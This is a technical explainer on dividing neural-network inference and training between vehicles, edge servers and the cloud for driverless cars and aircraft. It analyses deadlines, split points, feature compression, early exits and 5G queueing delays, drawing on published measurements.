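# Federated and edge-distributed learning for autonomous vehicles and aircraft: effects on latency, reliability and security

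## Where the computing happens in a driverless car or an aircraft

In a driverless car, neural networks turn measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings and then into a path to follow. A neural network consists of many simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on stored numbers called parameters. Aircraft use neural networks far less so far, though manufacturers are working on networks that find a runway in a camera image, and researchers have flown small drones with a network setting the thrust of each motor.

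Engineers train such a network by adjusting its parameters using data, usually a great deal of recorded driving or flying. Running the trained network on new input to get an output, such as the position of a pedestrian in the latest camera frame, is called inference. Training can take weeks, and a day's delay does little harm beyond the added expense, but inference in a moving vehicle repeats many times a second and has to finish on time.

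### Three places to compute

The computing for a driverless car or an aircraft can run on board, on an edge server or in the cloud. An edge server is a computer close to the vehicle in the network, for example at a mobile-phone base station or an airport. The cloud is a remote data centre. Machines further from the vehicle can be larger, and many vehicles can share them, but their results have further to travel and depend on more equipment that the vehicle's maker does not control.

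In a robotaxi run by Waymo, the Alphabet company that carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, the onboard computer sits in the trunk. An edge server might stand beside a phone mast a kilometre away, and the cloud servers might be in another state. For an Airbus airliner approaching a small airport with an experimental system that locates the runway from camera images, the equivalents are the computers in its avionics bay, a server room at the airport, and a data centre belonging to the airline or the manufacturer.

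*Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a survey written at China Southern Airlines, gives rough time targets for these tiers. Work that a device shares with a nearby edge server should finish within 100 milliseconds. Work shared with the cloud takes from 100 milliseconds to seconds, which the survey classes as unsuitable for hard real-time use. The survey provides no measurements to support these design targets.

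The word "edge" can refer to computers in different places. Li and colleagues use it for both a computer on the aircraft and one in the control tower. Waymo uses "edge compute" for the machine in the trunk, and Airbus uses "Edge-AI" for processing in the aircraft. A cable inside a fuselage and a radio link to an airport fail in very different ways, so evidence that on-board computing is fast and works offline does not apply to edge servers reached by radio.

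### The control loop and its deadlines

Inference in a vehicle is one part of a control loop. In the taxi, the cameras capture a frame and the lidar completes a scan. Networks detect the objects around the car, predict their movements and propose a path. Software checks the path, and commands go to the steering and brakes (the actuators). The car moves, the sensors measure the changed scene, and the cycle starts again. The landing system has a similar chain. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway image datasets, traces it from runway detection through pose estimation (working out the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway) to guidance.

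A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful to the control loop. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) use a budget of 100 milliseconds from sensor to actuator for immediate reactions. They assume 5 milliseconds for sensing and 3 for the final checks and the command to the actuators, which leaves 92 for everything in between. They allow 300 milliseconds for more deliberate decisions, but only where an on-board system can still react quickly by itself.

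Delay matters because a vehicle keeps moving while its computer processes an image. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300. An airliner on approach, at about 70 metres per second, covers 7 metres and 21 metres in the same times. If a neural network correctly locates a cyclist in a frame that is 300 milliseconds old, the car will brake for a position the cyclist has already left. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper on camera-driven control, treats safety as dependent on both accuracy and delay. Lower image resolution speeds up inference but can lose a small, critical cue such as a traffic light, and the best compromise changes with the scene and the available computing power.

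Small aircraft have even tighter limits. According to *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026), the inner loops that keep a drone level run 200 to 500 times a second. At 250 times a second, each cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, and starting the task more than half a millisecond late can destabilise the loop. Flight control is therefore "hard real-time", meaning that the designer has to guarantee the deadline under stated conditions, and a good average response time is not enough. A small neural network can meet such a limit on very modest hardware. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons fitted into 50 kilobytes of memory on the drone's own controller. Inference took about 93 microseconds and the whole loop about 138, roughly 3 percent of a 4-millisecond cycle. An external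 motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so these timings exclude the harder job of working out where the drone was.

The total delay from sensor to actuator can be too long even when every component meets its own deadline, and *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists a bound on that delay as a separate requirement. Suppose perception, planning and control each start a new cycle every 50 milliseconds, without coordination, and each finishes within 50. Data that arrives just after a stage has started waits nearly 50 milliseconds for the next cycle, then spends up to 50 more in processing. Over three stages, the total can approach 300 milliseconds. The paper also calls for software that detects a likely missed deadline while the computation is still running, early enough for the vehicle to switch to a safe action.

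### The usual arrangement today

Makers' current documents describe much the same arrangement, in which inference runs on board, training runs in data centres, and new models are delivered as software releases. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says that the driving system "operates entirely onboard". Its computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other develops a fault. These documents promote the companies' products, so their claims about performance call for some caution, but they are good evidence of where the computers are.

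Waymo trains its models outside the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that are too big to run in the car. Engineers use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, to make compact "student" models for the vehicle. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company extracts relevant recordings from the fleet's driving, labels them automatically, retrains the models and tests the result in simulation. It deploys a new version only after a safety review.

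Some models are too slow for moment-to-moment control, even when they run on board. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which combines images with text-like reasoning, to interpret rare scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. This model provides hints, while faster networks control the car. A separate on-board layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

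Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also describes central training. Tesla runs one training cluster in Texas with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s, a common data-centre chip. A second cluster has begun running training jobs while it is still being expanded. In April 2026, Tesla released version 14.3 of its supervised driving software, with changes that cut inference delay by up to 20 percent. Suppliers also promote central training. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) recommends using a model with 10 billion parameters as a teacher in the data centre and running a distilled version on the vehicle's computer.

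Aviation is more conservative. Airbus (2026) describes its camera-based landing aid as research, "far from commercial certification", and intends it to run on the aircraft so that it can work at airports without landing beacons. AI on board an aircraft must fit strict limits on power and computing, and engineers must account for the hardware's behaviour and every line of code. An avionics developer says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that its systems "don't learn on the aircraft".

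Aviation regulation favours models that stay fixed in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters do not change in operation, from "learning" AI, whose parameters do. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a designer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each version needs its own safety assurance, and the rigour required depends on how severe a failure could be. This limits how often a model can be updated, wherever it is trained. The agency regards assurance of models that learn in flight as a research problem.

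### Two ways of dividing the work

On-board computing and central training both have drawbacks. Parsa and colleagues point out that private cars are parked for about 95 percent of the day, so a powerful computer in each one is mostly idle. They estimate that on-board hardware for the largest class of driving model costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year. Central training is difficult because of the volume of data. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data per vehicle per day. Uploading even 20 terabytes a day would take about 1.9 gigabits per second around the clock, and much of the data is personal. In practice a company selects what to upload, as Waymo does, and the rest is never used for training.

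Split inference addresses the hardware problem by dividing a neural network between the vehicle and a remote computer. The vehicle runs the first layers on raw sensor data and sends the resulting intermediate values, called features, to an edge server or the cloud. The remote computer runs the remaining layers and returns a result, such as a planned path. The split point, the layer after which data leaves the vehicle, determines how much computing stays on board and how much data crosses the network. Because each remote result depends on the connection at that moment, Parsa and colleagues treat fully on-board inference as the reference case for safety.

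Federated learning changes where the model is trained. A server sends the current model to a group of clients, which may be cars, airlines or national data centres. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the change in the parameters, while the raw recordings stay with the client. The server combines the updates, in the simplest case by a weighted average, and sends out the new shared model for another round. None of this has to happen during a journey. A car could train the model while parked on its owner's drive, and an airline could train it on engine records in its own offices.

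The two choices are independent, and a car can use either without the other.

| Arrangement | Inference | Training | What leaves the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | On board | Data centre | Selected recordings |
| Split inference only | Partly on board, partly remote | Data centre | Features during the drive, selected recordings |
| Federated learning only | On board | At the clients, with a server for aggregation | Model updates |
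| Both | Partly on board, partly remote | At the clients, with a server for aggregation | Features during the drive, model updates |

Losing the connection is more serious for split inference than for federated learning alone, because the next remote answer does not arrive and the vehicle needs a fallback within a fraction of a second. A car that uses only federated learning keeps driving with the model it already has, and its update reaches the server late or misses a round.

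Avionics engineers have long used "federated" in a sense unrelated to federated learning. In federated avionics, each function, such as the autopilot, flight management or the displays, has its own computer, which helps keep a fault in one computer from spreading. The usual alternative, integrated modular avionics, puts several functions on shared computers and isolates them from each other in software. Both terms describe equipment inside a single aircraft, whether or not it carries a neural network.

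### The claim and its four questions

Advocates of keeping computation near the data usually promise several benefits at once. Li and colleagues list faster response, continued operation without a connection and a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points at which an intruder can interfere, and conclude that the resulting services are resilient. The promise bundles together four questions, and the answers need not agree:

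1. Does the answer arrive before its deadline, including in the slowest cases?
2. What can the vehicle still do when the connection fails?
3. Which openings for an attacker does the arrangement close, and which does it create?
4. Does the vehicle perform its function correctly and consistently, and can its maker show this to a regulator?

The security benefit looks less simple than promised. Sending features or updates instead of raw video puts less data on outside links, but a federated server accepts contributions from many clients, any of which could be hostile. Li and colleagues themselves mention analyses of a combined split and federated scheme that found risks of poisoning (the corruption of training data or updates) and of private data leaking through the training signals.

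They also place privacy and security under one heading, as much of this literature does. Privacy concerns who can learn what from the data. Security concerns whether the system withstands deliberate misuse, and safety concerns whether it injures people, with or without an attacker. A fleet could protect privacy by keeping every recording inside its cars and still have a security failure if it accepted a corrupted update from one of them. An encrypted, authenticated braking command that arrives 300 milliseconds late is secure but may be unsafe. The airliner's runway network runs on board with frozen parameters and no outside link to attack, but it could still misidentify a taxiway as the runway.

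## Splitting a neural network between vehicle, edge server and cloud

Some detection networks are too slow for the computer in the car. BEVFormer combines images from six cameras into a single overhead map of the objects around a vehicle. On a Jetson Orin, a 30-watt embedded computer, it took 673 milliseconds per set of images, nearly seven times the 100-millisecond limit for immediate reactions. Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues (2026) measured that delay in *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, then moved most of BEVFormer to a server at the University of Luxembourg, which their test car reached over public 4G and 5G networks.

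### From camera frame to remote answer

In split inference, each frame goes through six steps. The details here come from the Luxembourg system.

1. The car runs the first layers on board. They turn the six images into features, in this case grids of numbers recording where in each image certain learned patterns appear.
2. The car compresses the features. It clips extreme values to the 10th and 90th percentiles and then applies zlib, a lossless compression method. For 32-bit features from the first layer, this cuts the data rate at ten frames a second from 520 megabits per second to 10.5.
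3. The car uploads the compressed features. It uses UDP, a protocol that does not resend lost packets, because the researchers put low delay ahead of complete delivery.
4. The server decompresses the features and runs the remaining layers.
5. The server returns the result, a list of objects with their positions, sizes and orientations.
6. The car checks the result before acting on it.

The loop that Hawlader and colleagues publish ends with the fifth step, so the check is up to the car's designer. At a minimum, the car has to match each answer to its frame and discard answers that are too old. It can also compare the answer with its own sensor data. If the radar detects an obstacle ahead but the server reports an empty lane, the car should not speed up. *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this as one problem with two parts: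 when a car should request remote reasoning and how the answer should enter a system that the car still controls.

### Choosing the split point

A later split point means the car has to run more layers on board, but it often makes the upload smaller because many image networks shrink their data as they go. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) measured data size layer by layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The amount of data grew sharply in the first convolutional layers, which slide hundreds of small filters across the picture. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, then cut it by a factor of up to 4.7, and the final layers reduced it to a single label. Computing time was also uneven across layers, with one layer near the end taking 45 percent of the total.

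Neurosurgeon uses such profiles to choose a split automatically. It predicts each layer's running time from the layer's type and size, adds the time needed to upload that layer's output at the current network speed, and picks the split with the lowest total. In tests on eight image, speech and language applications, it was on average 3.1 times faster than sending everything to the cloud. These were tasks for a phone assistant, with no vehicle involved, but the calculation is the same for a car:

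total delay = on-board time + (size of the features ÷ upload bandwidth) + server time + return time

The table gives a worked example using the Luxembourg measurements for 32-bit numbers. The on-board, server and return times are as measured, while the upload times are calculated for a fast link and a slow one.

| Split after layer | On board (ms) | Features per frame (megabits) | Server and return (ms) | Total at 100 Mbit/s (ms) | Total at 10 Mbit/s (ms) |
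|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 1.05 | 35.0 | 73.4 | 167.9 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 0.84 | 30.6 | **69.9** | 145.5 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 26.8 | 71.4 | 132.6 |
| 4 | 46.2 | 0.59 | 24.0 | 76.1 | **129.2** |
| 5 | 60.5 | 0.54 | 20.9 | 86.8 | 135.4 |

The best split is after layer 2 on the fast link and after layer 4 on the slow one. Moving the split from layer 2 to layer 4 adds 15.3 milliseconds of computing in the car, while the smaller upload saves 2.5 milliseconds on the fast link and 25 on the slow one. A real mobile network also adds a fixed delay to each upload, but this would raise every total by about the same amount and would not change the best split. On the slow link, even the best split in this table exceeds a budget of 100 milliseconds.

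### Lower precision and the 360-degree results

A network can also store its numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, which shortens both the computation and the upload. Hawlader and colleagues tested all three precisions at five split points. They measured accuracy with the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1. Half the score depends on how reliably the network finds objects, and half on how well it estimates their position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. Each cell below gives the end-to-end delay followed by the score. In the first row, the whole network runs on board, optimised with NVIDIA's TensorRT software.

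| Split after layer | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 491.9 ms, 0.52 | 262.7 ms, 0.52 | 198.9 ms, 0.51 |
| 1 | 128.7 ms, 0.52 | 109.0 ms, 0.51 | 73.8 ms, 0.47 |
| 2 | 119.6 ms, 0.50 | 84.7 ms, 0.49 | 77.1 ms, 0.46 |
| 3 | 113.5 ms, 0.48 | 88.7 ms, 0.47 | 77.7 ms, 0.44 |
| 4 | 124.7 ms, 0.47 | 90.0 ms, 0.46 | 65.5 ms, 0.43 |
| 5 | 137.7 ms, 0.46 | 77.2 ms, 0.45 | 61.9 ms, 0.43 |

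The fastest setting, 8-bit numbers with a split after layer 5, took 61.9 milliseconds. Of these, 12.7 were spent on board and 36.3, more than half the total, on transmission in both directions. Splitting after layer 1 with 16-bit numbers kept 98 percent of the 32-bit accuracy at 85 percent of the delay, but it took 109 milliseconds, missing the study's target of 100. The researchers recommend 16-bit numbers with a split after layer 3 as a practical compromise, although splitting after layer 2 was both faster and more accurate in their results.

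The fastest split setting answers in under a third of the time that the 8-bit network takes when it runs entirely on board, but its accuracy score is about a sixth lower. The loss comes from how the car processes the features before sending them, not from splitting itself, because the same layers still run in the same order. At 32 bits, clipping is the only step that discards information (zlib restores its input exactly), so it must explain the fall from 0.52 with a split after layer 1 to 0.46 with a split after layer 5. Milder clipping would probably recover some accuracy but make the upload larger.

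The link delays come from drives on public roads with ordinary mobile coverage, which is better evidence than most of this literature offers. The accuracy scores come from nuScenes, a fixed set of recorded drives, so nobody has yet measured how well the split network detected objects around the test car. Small differences between neighbouring results mean little. With 8-bit numbers, the upload took longer when the network was split after layer 3 than after layer 1, although it carried about a third less data, which suggests the radio conditions changed between runs. The server used four data-centre processors, drawing about 3,000 watts in total, to serve a single car.

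### Changing the split on the road

The best split depends on bandwidth, which changes as a car moves, so Hawlader and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that chooses the split and the precision for each frame. It estimates the current bandwidth, then goes through the 15 settings in order of accuracy and picks the first whose predicted delay is within the limit. If none is, it picks the fastest setting, and the result arrives late.

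The algorithm was tested on 654 seconds of bandwidth measurements from a drive through Porto, where the upload speed averaged 25.8 megabits per second. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds and all the bandwidth available, it was about 15 percent more accurate than the fastest fixed setting and did not miss more deadlines. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the gain almost vanished because very few settings were fast enough.

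This test probably overstates the algorithm's performance. It calculates upload time as data divided by bandwidth, with no fixed delay. For the most accurate setting, that gives 35 milliseconds at 30 megabits per second, a typical upload speed on the Luxembourg route, but the measured upload there took 65.8 milliseconds. The test also assumes that the car can estimate its bandwidth reliably. The researchers leave trials of the complete adaptive system in a moving car to future work.

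Switching between split points can also be slow, because designers often train a separate version of the network for each one, and the on-board computer has to load the new version first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DS-Net* that this took between 3 and 13 seconds on two small Jetson computers, far too long for a link that can weaken within the length of a street. They instead put all the split points into one network. Each point has its own compression path, and the computer activates only the one it needs, which reduced switching time to between 2 and 5 milliseconds. When they varied the bandwidth limit between 1 and 30 megabits per second, the system moved to its deepest split as the link slowed and back to an earlier one as it recovered.

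The benefit of splitting a network also depends on the on-board computer. At 10 megabits per second, DS-Net cut the delay of one object detector from 192.1 to 82.6 milliseconds on the weaker of the two boards, but only from 77.2 to 61.2 milliseconds on the stronger. As on-board computers improve, splitting a network of a given size becomes less worthwhile.

### How far features can shrink

DS-Net compresses features much more than the Luxembourg system does. It reduces the number of feature grids, then keeps only the sign of each value, which turns a 32-bit number into a single bit. At the deepest split, this shrank the features from 5,200 kilobytes to 3.

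On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detection score fell from 56.7 to 53.3 percent. On VisDrone, a set of pictures taken from drones, it fell from 35.4 to 29.7, a much larger relative loss. Drone pictures contain many small objects that cover few pixels, and this kind of compression destroys fine detail. Sending the average and spread of the original values in each grid, along with a coarse map of where objects probably are, recovered most of the loss. This increased the upload to 12 kilobytes and raised the scores to 56.2 and 34.2. These scores come from fixed test sets and do not show whether the objects still missed are unimportant or critical to safety, such as the only person in a field where a drone is about to land.

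Industry is working on a common format for features. MPEG, the group behind many video-coding standards, has published a committee draft called Feature Coding for Machines, which reuses existing video codecs so that devices can compress features with chips they already contain. The ISO/IEC (2026) entry for the draft lists 9 May 2026 as the start of its ballot. According to *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), the emerging standard and most earlier research deal with convolutional features, and the next big challenge is compressing the features of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The Luxembourg system avoids this problem by splitting BEVFormer in its convolutional part, before the transformer layers.

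*Compressing AI Traffic* (Heidari, Tavakoli and Kannala, 2026) splits a vision-language model between its image encoder and its language decoder. It compresses the data passing between the two with an existing ISO codec for neural networks, which does not require retraining the model.

### When a later split sends more data

Lidar networks can behave quite differently from AlexNet. *3D Point Cloud Object Detection on Edge Devices for Split Computing* (Noguchi and Azumi, 2025) splits the lidar detector Voxel R-CNN between a Jetson Orin Nano and an edge server, using recorded scans from the KITTI driving dataset. The detector first groups the laser points into small cubes (voxelisation), then applies a series of convolutional layers.

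The detector took 322 milliseconds per scan when it ran entirely on the Jetson. Splitting it straight after voxelisation cut this to 93.9 milliseconds, and the device sent 1.18 megabytes, compared with an average of 1.84 megabytes for the raw scan. Splitting after the first convolutional layer took 138 milliseconds and sent 7.23 megabytes. Splitting after the second took 426 milliseconds, longer than with no split, and sent 29.0 megabytes. A later split would not have helped, because the detector's last stage needs the outputs of the second, third and fourth convolutional layers, and the device would have to send all of those it had already computed.

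The transfer times in this experiment imply a link speed of about 500 to 750 megabits per second, whereas Hawlader and colleagues measured 25 to 35 for uploads on the road. At 30 megabits per second, even the smallest of the three uploads would take about 315 milliseconds, nearly as long as the whole detection takes on the Jetson, so splitting would lose its advantage. The results may still hold for a roadside lidar with a fibre connection, a use that Noguchi and Azumi also have in mind. Where privacy matters, they prefer the slower split after the first convolutional layer because they assume its output reveals less than the voxels do. Whether it does depends on how well an attacker can reconstruct a scene from features.

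### The return path

Many studies count the time to upload features but ignore the time to return the result, because a label or list of detected objects is tiny by comparison. DS-Net's delay figures also exclude the return. Danek, Becvar and Janes (2025) measured both directions in *Real-World Modeling of Computation Offloading for Neural Networks with Early Exits*. They built a small 5G network connecting an edge server to an onboard computer with a slow Intel Atom processor, and repeated each road-sign recognition experiment 250 times.

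The returned result was only 1.6 kilobits, which takes less than 0.2 milliseconds to send at the measured download speed. The return still took more than 7 milliseconds because every download had a fixed delay of 7.19 milliseconds while the network scheduled, buffered and processed it, so making the result smaller would save almost nothing. Uploads had a fixed delay of 22.81 milliseconds, so a later split could not reduce the upload time below that, however little data it sent.

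At 10 megabits per second, DS-Net was 16 milliseconds faster than on-board inference on the stronger of its two boards. It would lose nearly half of that gain if its return path took the 7 milliseconds that Danek and colleagues measured.

In their own test, sending the whole image to the edge server was up to 2.5 times faster than processing it on board, and splitting the network at any later point was slower than sending the whole image. The Atom processor was so much slower than the server that each extra layer run on board added more time than the smaller upload saved. A car with a modern graphics processor would give a different result.

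### Early exits

A network can also avoid the link for easy images. An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network, which gives an answer at once if it is confident enough. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, measure confidence by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that the exit assigns to each possible answer. Suppose an exit assigns a traffic light a 98 percent probability of being red, 1 percent amber and 1 percent green. The entropy (using natural logarithms) is about 0.11. If the probabilities are 40, 30 and 30 percent, the entropy is about 1.09. With a threshold of 0.3, the network outputs "red" for the first image at this exit and continues processing the second in deeper layers.

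Adding two early exits to a 110-layer network for small photographs cut the average time on a graphics processor from 70.9 to 37.2 milliseconds and lowered accuracy from 80.7 to 79.2 percent. In this test, 41.5 percent of the images left at the first exit and 13.8 percent at the second. The other 44.7 percent went through every layer and both exit classifiers, so early exits lower the average delay but do not help the slowest cases, which are the ones that miss deadlines.

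In a split network, the designer can place an exit just before the split point, so that the car handles easy frames itself and uploads features only for difficult ones. For example, it might process a frame of an empty road in daylight on board, but send features to the server when a cyclist is half hidden behind a van. This greatly reduces data traffic, but it makes the car most dependent on its connection in difficult scenes, when a good result is especially important.

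The exit must also come late enough to be useful. When Danek and colleagues had the network classify every road sign at the first exit, regardless of confidence, 32 percent of the answers were right, compared with 93 percent at the end of the network. Most of the improvement came by the third exit.

How many layers a network needs depends on the task. *Nav-EE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested early exits in vision-language models for driving. In one model with 32 layers, 14 were enough to recognise vehicles as accurately as the full model, but traffic lights needed 25. The system uses the car's map to predict the next task and selects the exit layer for it in advance. In a real vehicle with a powerful graphics card and no remote server, this cut inference time from 600 to 300 milliseconds. The method picks the first layer whose average accuracy on the training data matches that of the full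 model, so the early layer may not get the same images right.

The most serious danger is a wrong answer given with high confidence at an early exit. Processing stops there and the server never receives the features, so the deeper layers cannot correct the mistake. Neural networks are often overconfident. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) gives an example in which a network stopped processing an image at the fifth layer, the first to pass a 75 percent confidence threshold, and gave a wrong answer.

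The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts the confidence values so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not enough. Calibration describes how often one exit is right, but the decision to stop also depends on whether later layers would do better. When an image is too hard for every layer, a well-calibrated network gives it low confidence and processes it to the end without any benefit. A split system would also upload it needlessly.

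Kubaty and colleagues instead train the exit score to predict whether further computing is worthwhile, which gave better accuracy for the same amount of computing in their image tests. An image that no layer can identify then gets a high exit score and exits early. This saves computation, but a car could not treat a high score as a sign that the answer is correct. It would need a second estimate, of the answer's uncertainty, so that it could slow down for an object the network cannot identify.

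## Whether a remote answer arrives in time

A remote answer has to reach the car before the control loop's deadline, and the carmaker controls only some of the steps involved. Parsa and colleagues calculated how long each step would take in New York City, which has about 2.2 million registered vehicles and 10,000 mobile-phone cells (a cell is the area that one set of antennas serves). Their analytical model of the city combines published figures for radio links and processors with queueing theory, and they did not check the results with driving tests. Other researchers have measured 5G networks from moving vehicles, and their figures are a good test of the model's assumptions.

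### What the car uploads

The car in this calculation uploads data ten times a second. Parsa and colleagues compare three choices of what to send:

| The car uploads | Upload rate (Mbit/s) | Computing left on board (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed raw sensor data | 100 | 5 |
| Features | 25 | 550 |
| Scene queries | 3 | 2,900 |

The last column is for the largest class of driving model, which would need 3,000 trillion operations per second if it ran entirely on board. Scene queries are compact summaries that the car produces by running the transformer encoder as well as the first layers. They put little load on the radio link, but the car still does about 97 percent of the computing, so offloading the rest saves very little hardware.

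Driving models fall into three classes. Compact end-to-end networks turn sensor data into a planned path in a single pass. Vision-language models are considerably larger. Vision-language-action models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, combine perception, reasoning and the choice of path in one large network, and they need about 35 times as much computing per decision as the compact networks.

### Adding up the delays

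The table adds up the time each step takes when a car uploads features over 5G-Advanced, an upgrade to ordinary 5G. The inference times are for NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

| Step | Vision-language model (ms) | Vision-language-action model (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 5 |
| First layers on board | 8 | 8 |
| Radio uplink | 1 | 1 |
| Routing to the edge server | 2 | 2 |
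| Queue for a GPU | 5 | 5 |
| Inference of the remaining layers | 58 | 145 |
| Radio downlink | 2 | 2 |
| Final checks and actuation | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **84** | **171** |

The vision-language model takes 84 milliseconds in total, within the 100-millisecond budget for immediate reactions, as long as the car never has to wait its turn to transmit. A compact network takes 27 milliseconds in total because its inference needs only about 1 millisecond.

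The vision-language-action model would miss the budget even with an instantaneous radio link, because sensing, the on-board layers, inference and actuation alone take 161 milliseconds. It does fit the 300-millisecond budget for decisions backed by a faster on-board system.

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2.3 metres in 84 milliseconds, 2.8 metres in 100, 4.8 metres in 171 and 8.3 metres in 300.

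The GPU spends most of the 145 milliseconds reading memory. The model produces its answer in small steps, and the GPU rereads the model's parameters at each step. Alpamayo takes 16 steps to reason, reading 15.6 gigabytes in each, and 17 steps to lay out the path, reading 22.9 gigabytes in each. That comes to about 639 gigabytes, which takes 114 milliseconds to read at a sustained 5,600 gigabytes per second.

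Software changes could shorten this considerably. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the reading time, though the total would still be about 114 milliseconds. A decoder that produces the whole path at once would need only tens of milliseconds, which could bring the total below 100. Parsa and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a conservative upper bound. Even without these changes, they expect faster memory to bring the fixed delays, excluding network delay, under 100 milliseconds in 2027.

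### Why delay rises sharply in a full cell

The totals above leave out the wait for radio capacity, which depends on how many cars share the cell. Parsa and colleagues use a standard queueing formula for the average wait:

average wait = (data per upload ÷ cell capacity) × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of the cell's capacity that the cars use. At 25 megabits per second and ten uploads a second, each upload is 2.5 megabits. A 5G-Advanced cell in this calculation carries about 700 megabits per second, so the first part of the formula is about 3.6 milliseconds. The second part grows without limit as the load approaches 1, because the cell has less and less spare capacity to clear a backlog.

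The next table applies the formula to different numbers of cars. Its last column uses a companion formula for the slowest cases to give a wait that at most one upload in 100,000 should exceed. Both columns ignore interference between cars, which would make the waits somewhat longer.

| Cars in the cell | Load | Average wait (ms) | Wait exceeded at most once in 100,000 uploads (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
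| 5 | 18% | 0.8 | 43 |
| 10 | 36% | 2.0 | 61 |
| 20 | 71% | 8.9 | 155 |
| 25 | 89% | 30 | 454 |
| 27 | 96% | 96 | 1,481 |

The average wait grows by about a millisecond when the number of cars rises from 5 to 10, but by 66 milliseconds when it rises from 25 to 27. Without interference, 28 cars would use all of the cell's capacity. Interference lowers that limit to about 27.

If a tenth of New York's vehicles were automated and 45 percent of those were driving at once, the average cell would contain about ten of them, which is within its limit. Parsa and colleagues note that the busiest cells may have three to five times the average load. At that load, 30 to 50 cars uploading features would exceed the cell's limit. Ordinary 5G has less capacity, and the average cell would be full once about 9 percent of the city's vehicles were automated, or 2 percent if they uploaded raw sensor data.

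### Why the slowest answers matter most

With ten cars in the cell, the average wait of 2 milliseconds brings the vision-language model's total to 86, within the 100-millisecond budget. In the slowest cases, though, the wait for radio capacity alone could reach 61 milliseconds, and the model's fixed steps take 74, which leaves only 26 for the radio link, routing and queues. The formula gives an upper limit, so real waits may be shorter, but a designer who has to guarantee the deadline cannot count on that.

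This is why engineers look at tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests. Parsa and colleagues allow no more than one late answer in 100,000. A car that makes ten requests a second makes 36,000 an hour, so at this limit it would get a late answer about every 2.8 hours. In a fleet with 1,000 cars on the road, one of them would get a late answer every ten seconds on average.

The target also doesn't limit how many misses can occur in a row. Ten consecutive misses every 28 hours would meet it, but the car would go one second without a remote answer. This is much more dangerous than ten separate misses, each of which the car might handle by continuing on its last valid path.

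Queues for GPUs are easier to shorten than queues for the radio link. An operator can meet the target for GPU waiting time by installing roughly 15 to 25 percent more processors than average demand requires, whereas adding radio capacity may require more spectrum or base stations.

Distance to the server also affects the slowest messages. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) models messages that travel between vehicles through the mobile network. With a central server, the average delay was 16.7 to 29.4 milliseconds, depending on traffic, but the 99.99th percentile was 50.8 to 77.5 milliseconds. The link between the mobile network and the server accounted for 43 milliseconds of the delay in the slowest cases, compared with 10.3 on average. Putting the server inside the mobile network avoids that link, which is a good argument for edge servers, but the radio delay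 remains.

Parsa and colleagues tested 1,296 combinations of model, upload type, network and fleet. Under the one-in-100,000 target, 487 of them met the 100-millisecond budget with 2026 hardware, and none of those used a vision-language-action model. With a 300-millisecond budget, 903 combinations passed, including 293 of the 432 that used a vision-language-action model.

### How fast real cars can upload

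The 1 millisecond for the uplink covers a short radio time slot and occasional retransmissions, but not the time needed to send all 2.5 megabits of a frame's features. Sending them would add only 3.6 milliseconds if a car had the whole cell to itself. At a steady 25 megabits per second, the minimum rate in the calculation, it would take the entire 100 milliseconds.

Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured the best rates a car could get while driving around Minneapolis. Upload speeds averaged 47 megabits per second on AT&T, 71.8 on Verizon and 77.7 on T-Mobile. At those speeds, sending 2.5 megabits takes between 32 and 53 milliseconds. The vision-language model leaves about 17 milliseconds for the upload, which would require nearly 150 megabits per second. The highest peak on any of the three networks was 174 megabits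 per second.

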